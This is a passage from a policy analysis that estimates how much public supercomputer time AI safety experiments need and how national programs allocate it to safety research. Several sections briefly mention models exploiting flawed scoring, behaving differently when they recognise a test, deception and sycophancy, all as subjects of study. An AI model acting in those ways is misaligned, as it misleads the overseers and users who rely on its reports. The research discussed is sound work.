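Final training runs also account for a small part of what companies spend on compute for research and development. Denain and Wu estimate their share at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% for the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% for its competitor MiniMax. The rest went on trial runs, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the money, because research tends to use chips less efficiently.

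Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute the leading developers had at the end of 2025, expressed as a number of H100s:

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | Number of Isambard-AIs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 320 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 291 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 218 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 183 |
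| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 113 |

The uncertainty range for OpenAI is wide, from 1.25 million to 2.19 million. In 2025 OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving customers. Half of its year-end fleet could do a year of Isambard-AI's work in about 55 hours.

Public machines compare better with smaller companies. MiniMax spent $141 million on research and development compute in the year to September 2025. At the prices Denain and Wu assume, $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour, that would buy 47 million to 94 million GPU-hours. Isambard-AI's maximum yearly output is at the bottom of that range. So one national machine, given entirely to one team, would roughly support a developer of MiniMax's size, but governments divide such machines among hundreds of projects.

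### Apertus

Apertus, a fully open model, shows what a public machine can do when its operators prioritize one project. The Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich released it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) in September 2025, including its data pipeline and training code. They trained the 70-billion-parameter version on Alps, a Swiss research supercomputer with 10,752 GH200 chips, about twice as many as Isambard-AI.

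*Apertus* (2025) reports that training used 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifteenth of 10^26, and about 6 million GPU-hours. The same training would occupy all of Isambard-AI for about 46 days at the same efficiency, or use up six awards of a million GPU-hours each.

The run used up to 4,096 chips at once and lasted about three months. Coles, Schuppli and colleagues (2026), in *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps*, describe how much help it needed. Early runs slowed down and crashed unpredictably. Engineers traced the problems to several separate causes:

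- Other users' jobs slowed the shared file system, so the team moved the training data to faster storage.
- A fault in the Linux kernel, set off by the GPU driver, kept crashing nodes.
- Cached files filled memory that the GPUs needed, so CSCS began checking that at least 90% of each GPU's memory was free before a job could start.
- Congestion delayed control messages on the network, which took a software fix developed with the manufacturers.

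CSCS also moved chips from its other services to Apertus when deadlines approached. A safety group with an ordinary award could not expect any of this, although it might now benefit from the repairs.

Smaller models still have some of these problems. When the team turned to an 8-billion-parameter version, storage faults that engineers thought they had solved came back, because a smaller model processes text faster and so reads data faster.

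*Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on the successor, lists about 2 million GPU-hours, while the project was allocated 9 million. The new models also handle images and sound.

### What each kind of experiment needs

The compute a safety study needs depends mostly on whether researchers run a finished model, adjust it or train a new one. The estimates below are for H100-class chips.

| Experiment | Approximate compute | What would cover it |
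|---|---|---|
| Running and probing a model of 2.8 trillion parameters | 16 to 60 chips for as long as the study lasts | A Gateway award, for one to four weeks |
| Fine-tuning a 120-billion-parameter model once | 300 to 1,200 GPU-hours | A Gateway award |
| Reinforcement learning on a 32-billion-parameter model | 600 to 23,000 GPU-hours | A Gateway award or a medium-sized one |
| Training a 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch | 20,000 GPU-hours per version | A medium-sized award |
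| Automated research on small models | About 14 GPU-hours per trial, plus the agents' own compute | A Gateway award for the trials, and credits or a larger award for the agents |
| Training a 70-billion-parameter model as Apertus did | 6 million GPU-hours | Much of a national machine for months |
| Testing a closed model or studying its internals | Few or no GPU-hours | Credits for testing; the developer's permission for internals |

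#### Running and probing a large model

For this kind of work, memory matters more than speed. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is the strongest open-weight model. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 5.6 TB at 16 bits each or 1.4 TB compressed to 4 bits (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*).

Each GH200 in DeltaAI has 96 GB of memory, so the full version needs at least 59 chips, or 60 on a machine that assigns them in nodes of four. The compressed version needs 16. A Gateway award of 10,000 GPU-hours would run the full version for a week or the compressed one for 26 days. Compression is fine for many tests of behaviour, but it slightly changes the internal values that interpretability researchers want to measure.

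The arithmetic is modest by comparison. The model uses about 104 billion parameters for each token, and each of those takes about two operations. Running 4,000 test questions of 1,000 tokens each would take about 8 × 10^17 FLOP, which is less than one GPU-hour at 40% utilisation.

However, utilisation can be far lower when a model writes text, because the chips must read its active parameters from memory for every new token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* calculates that a 70-billion-parameter model answering one prompt at a time would produce about 14 tokens a second at an A100's memory speed. That uses about 0.6% of the chip's peak computing speed. Researchers can raise the figure by running many prompts together, so that each reading of the parameters serves all of them. Even at 1% utilisation, the 4,000 questions would take 23 GPU-hours.

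Short studies would therefore use most of their award keeping the model loaded. Shared hosting at the National Deep Inference Fabric avoids this waste, though its largest models are much smaller than Kimi.

#### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a small, chosen set of examples. Safety researchers use it to create bad behaviour for study and to test ways of removing that behaviour.

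Fine-tuning a model takes more memory than running it. For a 70-billion-parameter model, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* counts 140 GB for the parameters alone but 560 GB for full training, which also stores gradients and optimizer state. At the same rate of 8 GB per billion parameters, a 120-billion-parameter model needs 960 GB and a 550-billion-parameter model needs 4,400 GB. On nodes of four GH200s, the smaller model would need at least 12 chips and the larger at least 48.

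The number of GPU-hours can still be modest. O'Brien and colleagues, who ran their inoculation study on Isambard-AI, prepared their 120-billion-parameter model with 300 million tokens of documents and another 300 million of ordinary text. If every parameter were used for every token, this stage would take 4.3 × 10^20 FLOP. That is about 300 GPU-hours at 40% utilisation, or 1,200 at 10%.

A Gateway award would easily cover that, but might not cover the whole study. The largest of the team's nine versions, with 1.8 billion tokens of documents and an equal amount of ordinary text, would alone take 1,800 to 7,300 GPU-hours by the same calculation.

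Turning a raw model into a complete assistant can take far more compute than changing one behaviour. For EngGPT2, it took about 4,000 GPU-hours. For the 70-billion-parameter Apertus 1.5, one stage of fine-tuning on long documents used 45.3 billion tokens. That stage would take at least 13,000 GPU-hours at 40% utilisation, and more in practice because long documents need extra computation.

The Apertus team added that stage after finding that ordinary fine-tuning had damaged the 8-billion-parameter version. Its score on a test of finding information in very long texts had fallen from 54.8 to 8.3, while its scores on short texts had not changed. A safety team could miss similar damage if it fine-tuned a model and then checked only short conversations. Testing behaviour over long tasks takes more compute, so applicants should include it in the hours they request.

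#### Reinforcement learning

Safety researchers use reinforcement learning to study, for example, how models learn to exploit a flawed scoring system. Such experiments are the hardest to budget for. The chips spend much of their time generating answers, which uses them inefficiently, and training may have to wait until enough answers are ready. Coles and colleagues add that the machine must run several copies of a model at once, which complicates memory and communication. In the EngGPT2 project, utilisation during fine-tuning and alignment stayed well below 10%. For reinforcement learning, Denain and Wu give 5% to 20% in their main text but 1% to 10% in their appendix.

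Training a 32-billion-parameter model on 200,000 prompts, about as many as Apertus 1.5 used, takes about 4.1 × 10^20 FLOP if the model writes eight 1,000-token answers to each prompt. Generating each token takes two operations per parameter, and training on it takes six.

| Utilisation | GPU-hours with answers of 1,000 tokens | GPU-hours with answers of 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 580 | 5,800 |
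| 5% | 2,300 | 23,000 |
| 1% | 11,500 | 115,000 |

The same experiment could use a small part of a Gateway award or nearly all of the largest Innovator award. Models that reason before they reply often produce longer answers. The Apertus team tried making the model always reason first, but decided against it partly because the long reasoning slowed training. Safety researchers often can't leave the reasoning out, because it may be what they want to study. They would do well to measure utilisation in a short trial before requesting a large award.

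#### Training small models from scratch

At 20,000 H100-hours for each full run, Geodesic's pretraining study would have fitted an Innovator award, but that route has since closed.

Repeating the study with a 70-billion-parameter model and the same text would take about 200,000 GPU-hours per version. Four versions would need 800,000, which is within the largest awards the UK has made. But larger models usually train on more text. If the text also grew tenfold, each version would need about 2 million GPU-hours and the full comparison about 8 million, more than it took to train Apertus.

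A safety comparison at this size takes a lot of compute because it needs at least two models that differ in only one respect, whereas a developer needs just one good model. If small differences matter, researchers should also repeat each run to measure the effect of chance, which multiplies the compute again. For most teams, a better use of a fixed award is to train several small models and then fine-tune a larger one to test the result.

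#### Automated alignment research

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents at Anthropic work as alignment researchers. In small open models, the agents reduced ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

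Trials in this kind of research can take little compute. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens takes 4.8 × 10^18 FLOP, or about 14 GPU-hours at 10% utilisation. A Gateway award would be enough for more than 700 such trials. A group of agents could design and interpret that many in three months, which few human teams could do.

The agents also need compute, possibly more than the trials do. A team could buy access to a closed model with cloud or API credits, which Gateway doesn't provide, or run Kimi K3.1 Pro on the public machine. Even the compressed version would use about 11,500 GPU-hours in 30 days, more than a full Gateway award.

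It isn't clear how much quality a team would lose by choosing an open-weight agent. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of tasks carried out through typed commands, Kimi scored 65.7% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4%. But Kimi ranked only 13th overall on Agent Arena, which rates agents by how real sessions with users turn out. Research involves long, loosely defined tasks, so the Agent Arena result may be more relevant.

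Automated research therefore changes what an award needs to cover. Awards measured only in training hours would cover the trials but not the compute needed to run the AI researcher. The inference-focused machine that the UK plans for 2028 would suit this work better than Isambard-AI does, and until then a mixture of chip time and API credits is more practical. A method that works on small models also needs testing on larger ones, as the inoculation study showed, so successful agents would soon create demand for bigger awards.

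### Queues, time limits and unfamiliar chips

Teams can seldom use their hours all at once or whenever they like. Supercomputers use a scheduler, a program that puts jobs in a queue and starts each one when enough chips are free. Schedulers usually also limit how long a job can run, so that one user can't occupy the machine for weeks.

A run of 20,000 GPU-hours on 256 GPUs takes about 78 hours. If jobs can last at most 24 hours, the team must split the run into four jobs. If each of the last three then waits 12 hours in the queue, the run takes almost five days instead of just over three.

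The Apertus team similarly had to split its work across a chain of jobs. Each job saved a copy of the model shortly before its time ran out, and the next job continued from there. CSCS also gave the team longer time limits and its own priority in the queue.

Saving copies regularly also limits the work lost in a crash. Apertus saved one every 250 training steps, or about every 24 minutes at the speed Coles and colleagues report for 4,096 chips. A crash just before a save would have wasted some 1,600 GPU-hours, a sixth of a full Gateway award. A safety team using 64 chips would lose only about 26 GPU-hours in the same time, but it may have no engineer to set up the restarts. Restarting also lowers utilisation, which fell from 21% to 18% for the Beam team.

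Queues hinder some experiments more than others. A team fine-tuning small models can divide its work into hundreds of short jobs that fit into gaps between larger ones. Reinforcement learning is harder to schedule because it may need chips to generate outputs, score them and train the model at the same time. Queues hinder interactive probing most, because the researcher wants to see each result before choosing the next experiment.

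Some public machines also lack NVIDIA chips, which most published AI code runs on. Dawn had Intel chips, while its replacement, Zenith, and Finland's LUMI have AMD chips. Common frameworks such as PyTorch support all three makes, so an ordinary fine-tuning script may need few changes. Code written directly in CUDA, NVIDIA's programming system, needs rewriting for other chips. CSCS engineers, for example, wrote custom CUDA code for one mathematical function for Apertus after the standard version prevented training from starting. A small safety team that depended on such code could spend much of a three-month award adapting it.

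More specialised chips support even fewer kinds of experiment. According to CSET, NAIRR's original Argonne test facility included a rack of Groq chips that could run finished models but was not designed to train them. The rack would have suited large-scale behavioural testing of any model that Groq's software supported.

### What GPU-hours can't buy

Some safety questions concern a particular closed model, such as whether the newest Claude or GPT could help someone carry out a cyberattack, or whether it behaves differently when it recognises a test. To answer them, evaluators need API credits and permission to send requests that the developer might otherwise block.

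Studying a closed model's internals or training takes more cooperation from the developer, since only the developer has materials such as the model's checkpoints. Outsiders can repeat some published methods on open-weight models, as the Greek team on Leonardo set out to do with Anthropic's work, but the results may not hold for the closed model.

How serious this limit is depends partly on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

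A three-month lag is small for most alignment research. A method for detecting deception that works on Kimi would be informative about closed models of similar ability. But the lag varies by skill. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities, where even a short delay matters because evaluators want to find dangerous abilities before criminals do. Companies may also have stronger unreleased models, as Raschka notes, so the lag behind the real frontier is probably longer.

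Slow access adds to the delay. Kimi was 64 days behind closed models when Moonshot released its weights. A team that applied for a Gateway award that day would have started about a month later, studying abilities that closed models had reached three months earlier. NAIRR's main research route can take more than three months from application to first use, so a team using it could have started more than five months behind.

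## How far the programs favour safety work

Suitable machines do little for safety research unless safety teams get time on them, and how much they get depends on how each program chooses projects. The shares in the table below refer to safety work in the narrow sense.

| Program | Safety in the purpose | Safety in the latest call | Safety in the scoring | Time reserved for safety | Known share of projects | Known share of GPU-hours | Cash for staff |
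|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR | "Interpretability, security, and trust" | Interpretability only | Main theme in the first call only | No hours; up to $1 million in OpenAI credits | Unknown | Unknown | No |
| NDIF | One aim among many | No calls; researchers register | No scoring | None, but the service suits interpretability | Unknown | Unknown | No |
| AIRR, open routes | In 2023, not now | Not a priority area | No | None | Unknown | Unknown | No |
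| AISI's capacity on AIRR | Yes | No open call | AISI decides | Yes, amount unpublished | Presumably nearly all | Presumably nearly all | Not applicable |
| Alignment Project | Yes | Yes | Yes | Up to £5 million in cloud credits | All 60 | All, hours unpublished | Yes |
| EuroHPC | "Trustworthy" AI | "Ethical" AI | No | None | 0 or 1 of about 70 AI projects sampled | Unknown | No |
| Canada's general competition | No | No | No | None | Unknown | Unknown | No |
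| CalCompute | "Safe" AI | No call yet | Undecided | None | Not built | Not built | Undecided |

Of the bodies covered here, only AISI currently selects projects for their value to safety, and only its Alignment Project pays for staff. A program's stated purpose is a poor guide to what it supports, as EuroHPC and CalCompute show. No program that takes open applications for time on public machines appears to reserve a published number of hours for safety.

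### Four designs

Time on most public machines is awarded through open merit review, in which safety proposals compete with all others on scientific quality. Safety's share of the awarded hours then roughly follows its share of the requested hours, so safety research grows along with other fields. Its share can shrink if a call for proposals prioritises other fields, as the UK's did with fusion and materials.

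General programs can also speed up the research that safety work has to keep up with. Cursive, a startup with computing time on Isambard-AI, is building self-improving AI systems, according to NVIDIA's *How the UK Is Turning Sovereign AI Ambition Into Action*.

NAIRR's first round used a different design, a safety theme within a general call. A theme improves the chances of proposals that fit it, but how much it can raise their share of the awarded time depends on how scarce the hours are. In 2025 Canada's general competition awarded 31% of the GPU time that researchers requested. Suppose safety projects had made up 5% of the requested time. Without preference, they would have received about 5% of the awarded time. If reviewers had given them everything they asked for, they would have received 5 ÷ 31, or about 16%. In a program with enough hours for everyone, a theme would change nothing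 unless it attracted new applicants.

A safety theme would probably attract some applicants, including teams that rewrote an existing proposal to fit. NSF defined its theme broadly, and at most one of the projects named in the first announcements was safety work in the narrow sense.

Programmes favour safety work most when a safety body selects the projects. Practically all the compute that AISI hands out goes to safety work in the narrow sense, so the amount depends much more on how much capacity ministers give AISI than on who applies. Through the Alignment Project, AISI can also offer API credits, which researchers need for testing closed models, and an experienced alignment researcher to discuss the work with. The drawback is that if AISI underrates an approach to alignment, the people working on it have few other places in Britain to ask for compute.

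NDIF is an example of the last design, a service built for research relevant to safety. It has no panel and no competition. It changes the mix of research by making it cheap to look inside a large model, while training one stays expensive. This favours interpretability over other safety research, but it helps linguists who study language models as much as people who worry about deception. Researchers gain nothing by relabelling a project as safety work, since they don't have to argue that it is.

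### Why the safety share is hard to know

Counting projects can badly mislead readers about how a machine is used. The clearest evidence comes from DiRAC, which runs supercomputers for British particle physicists and astronomers. After each call, DiRAC publishes every project's leader, title, dates and hours on each machine.

Twelve projects with GPU time on one of these machines, Tursa, started between April and June 2026. Their titles allow a simple sort by field:

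| Field | Projects | GPU-hours | Share of projects | Share of GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle physics | 5 | 4.23 million | 42% | 89% |
| Astronomy and solar physics | 7 | 0.54 million | 58% | 11% |

Astronomers led most of the projects, but particle physicists received nearly all the computing time. One study of hadrons, the family of particles that includes protons, received 2.48 million GPU-hours, more than the other eleven projects combined. If NAIRR or AIRR divides its hours as unevenly, a count of projects could obscure a few very large safety awards, or it could include a respectable number of safety projects that share a tiny fraction of the hours.

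Searching titles for keywords also picks up unrelated projects. DiRAC's 2025 list includes a project called "Safety First", which received about 130,000 GPU-hours to test theories of how bars form in galaxies. Another, on "misaligned" discs around black holes, received 52,000. The full titles make clear that neither project is about AI safety. Such errors are harder to spot in a list of AI projects such as EuroHPC's, where "alignment" has several meanings.

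The AI programs make compute hours harder to count than necessary. NAIRR's public records cover many machines that use different units, at least one of EuroHPC's figures is in doubt, and AIRR doesn't appear to publish a list of projects.

DiRAC also has machines with different chips, and warns that hours on different services may not be directly comparable. It still publishes the hours, which lets readers make their own conversions. AIRR could adopt the same format and add a sentence or two on each project's aim, because the title of an AI project often doesn't show whether it concerns safety. For projects that need confidentiality, such as a startup's product or a test for dangerous capabilities, AIRR could publish only a total by category.

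### What an award is worth

Converting hours into money lets us compare them with grants. Renting an H100 cost $2.95 an hour on 28 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives $2.74 for actual transactions in mid-October, but a median of $3.53 for advertised rates. The *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* from the research firm SemiAnalysis gives $2.82 for the firm's own index.

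The next table uses $2.95 an hour and an exchange rate of $1.33 to the pound. It converts hours on older chips to equivalent H100 hours.

| Award or request | H100-hours | Value in dollars | Value in pounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest Gateway award | 10,000 | $29,500 | £22,000 |
| NAIRR sample request, GPU part only | 16,000 | $47,000 | £35,000 |
| Greek interpretability project on Leonardo | 63,000 | $186,000 | £140,000 |
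| Largest Innovator award | 150,000 | $443,000 | £333,000 |
| Largest Sovereign AI award | 1 million | $2.95 million | £2.2 million |
| Largest request in the UK's 2026 open access call | 1.4 million | $4.13 million | £3.1 million |

The Alignment Project's grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. A full Gateway award is worth less than half the smallest grant, so it can usefully supplement a grant but can't replace one. The largest possible award in the 2026 open access call was worth about three times the largest grant.

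A large reserve of compute can be worth nearly as much as a research program's funding. The 6 million GPU-hours that UKRI set aside for its Turing AI fellows would cost about £13 million to rent, nearly as much as the £15 million the Alignment Project started with. One per cent of Isambard-AI's maximum yearly output would cost about £1.1 million.

Market prices are only a rough guide to what these hours are worth to researchers. A team that can't sell its hours or exchange them for an engineer's salary may value them at less than the rental price. But a team with cash could not always have rented the chips instead. SemiAnalysis lists H100s rented without a contract as sold out from February to April 2026. Contract prices rose from $1.45–$1.95 an hour in October 2025 to $2.10–$2.70 in April 2026. An award in GPU-hours protects researchers from such increases, whereas cloud credits with a fixed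 cash value buy fewer hours when prices rise.

### Proposals to reserve time

The argument for reserving compute for safety research is that an ordinary compute subsidy lets the research grow without catching up with the rest of the field. Sastry and colleagues favoured targeted subsidies, and Gan saw little downside in most cases to a fixed safety share inside an AI company, but neither worked out how much of a public machine should go to safety.

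Britain has come closest to adopting a reserve, with AISI's dedicated track on AIRR. But the number of hours is unpublished, so nobody outside government can check how much compute the track provides.

European proposals have had less success. EuroHPC's access routes for 2026 include neither the compute fund for the AI Office that Bas and Acelas suggested nor the research tracks on trustworthiness that Renda considered.

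In its comments on the interim report of the US NAIRR task force, GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, proposed that larger allocations require additional review to address risks from the models that researchers might develop. This would restrain dangerous projects but would not reserve any compute for safety work. NSF has not adopted potential harm as a criterion for selecting projects.

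The largest reserve announced so far comes from a private company, Nvidia, which in October 2026 pledged computing worth $250 million over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026) lists the Oxford-led laboratory BOLD, the University College London-led project SOFAIR, and Imperial College London among the beneficiaries. Local cloud companies will supply the computing. As EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026) points out, the pledge is for capacity, not grants, so the laboratories still have to pay their own staff.

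At $2.95 an hour, $50 million would rent about 17 million H100-hours a year, more than a third of Isambard-AI's maximum output. The actual number depends on which chips Nvidia provides and how it prices them, since an hour on the newer B200 costs more than three times as much as an hour on an H100. Even so, no public program appears to have promised safety researchers anything on this scale. If Nvidia delivers, British universities will have less need of a public reserve to get enough compute. The case for a reserve would then rest more on independence from Nvidia, which sells chips to the companies whose systems many of these researchers will be testing.

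Other groups want preferential treatment too. *Capability, control and growth achieving sovereignty through open-source AI*, by the policy consultancy Public First, recommends preferential access to machines such as AIRR for British developers of open-source AI. Public First expects the direct cost to the public to be low because the machines already exist. But when a machine is full, every hour given to a favoured group is taken from another user. A safety reserve would displace other research in the same way, and its supporters should say which research that would be.

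### Whether compute is what researchers lack

The most serious doubt about reserving compute for safety research is that the field may be short of skilled people instead. In a 2023 CSET survey of more than 400 AI researchers, access to compute was not the primary or only constraint, and more respondents named talent than compute as an important factor in a project's success. Many safety organisations also lack senior researchers who can supervise newcomers, and more GPU-hours won't fix that shortage.

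Later evidence shows a shortage of compute in universities. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey of academic AI researchers in which a typical respondent could use about four GPUs at a time and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. The British government also acknowledges an "acute under-provision" of specialised public compute for researchers in its guidance on *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*.

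If a team's four GPUs were H100s and ran continuously, they would provide about 8,700 GPU-hours in three months, not much less than a full Gateway award. They could handle a great deal of fine-tuning on small models. But they couldn't hold even the compressed version of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which needs 16 chips, and one training run from *Alignment Pretraining* would take about seven months on them. A public award therefore helps such a team mainly by letting it use many chips at once.

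It is harder to show that additional compute leads to better research. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that papers using more compute tended to receive more citations, and recommended shared, affordable computing for researchers with few resources. This result is a correlation, however, and strong groups may attract both more compute and more citations. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) gives contrary evidence from leading conferences on language processing. Citations are also a weak measure of safety research, where a failed replication can matter more than a popular new method.

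There seems to be no comparable survey of alignment researchers. The nearest evidence comes from people who test models for dangerous abilities, and they complain about much more than a shortage of chips. Some told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks to study a model before its release. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), testers often share one connection to the model and quickly reach its usage limit. Good tests of security skills are also becoming too expensive to build, because larger tests use more compute. Public GPU-hours could help cover that cost where testers can use an open-weight model, but they can't give testers more time with a closed one.

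This evidence supports reserving a modest amount of compute for teams that already have engineers and a planned experiment, and giving everyone else both cash and compute. The Alignment Project comes closest to providing both, but it has no open round.

### Relabelling and idle hours

Any reserve gives applicants a reason to describe their work as safety research. A team that wants to train a language model could add a small study of robustness and apply for the safety hours. Such claims are hard to reject because safety and capability research overlap, a point Gan raised.

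Expert selection screened out proposals that were clearly not safety work, since every proposal to the Alignment Project had to pass on relevance, whatever its other strengths. A general panel of physicists and biologists would find relevance much harder to judge.

Experts can't settle every case, because some projects, such as training a model to follow instructions more faithfully, serve both purposes. For these, a panel could ask whether a company would probably pay for the work anyway. If so, the project has a weak claim on computing hours that exist because markets underpay for safety. Publishing abstracts and final reports would also discourage exaggeration, since other researchers could see how the team had used its hours.

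A more practical concern is that reserved GPU-hours could go unused, and they cannot be saved for later. If safety teams used only half of a reserve equal to 1% of Isambard-AI's capacity, about 240,000 GPU-hours a year would be wasted, with a rental value of roughly £530,000.

A program can avoid most of this loss by lending unused time to other researchers. UKRI's rules for the Turing AI fellows and Canada's rules for its national clusters already allow this. In a safety reserve, hours that nobody has booked by a set date could go back into the general queue.

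On one of its access routes, UKRI refuses requests to significantly delay an award's start date. A safety group that wins an award while it is still hiring an engineer could therefore lose weeks of a three-month allocation.

Britain probably has enough demand to fill a small reserve. The Alignment Project left 41 shortlisted teams without grants, although some were abroad and others needed money more than chips. One per cent of Isambard-AI would support about eight studies a year, each on the scale of the three new training runs in *Alignment Pretraining*. Ten per cent would support about 80, but British universities probably do not have that many well-planned experiments ready. Starting with a small reserve and expanding it once teams use it fully would be safer than choosing a large share in advance. Automated research could raise demand quickly, since a few people can now supervise hundreds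 of trials.

### When priorities change

A reserve may also disappear when a government's interests change. After a single call, NSF reduced safety from NAIRR's main theme to one focus area among many, and in less than two years AIRR's official purpose moved from the risks of frontier models to economic growth. Political disputes can extend to the machines themselves. Salmon reports that the Labour government and its predecessor argued at length over whether anyone had allocated the money for a planned supercomputer in Edinburgh.

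Writing safety into a program's legal purpose offers some protection, but California's experience shows that this does little without a budget. Private donors are no more dependable. Nvidia's pledge to Britain runs for five years, but its cloud offer to NAIRR was on pause by January 2026, two years after the pilot began.

Awarding a block of compute hours to named researchers for several years, as UKRI did for the Turing AI fellows, is probably more durable than naming a theme in a call. The government could still pause the work for an urgent national need, but to end it, a minister would have to take hours away from particular people mid-project, which is harder than dropping a theme from the next call.
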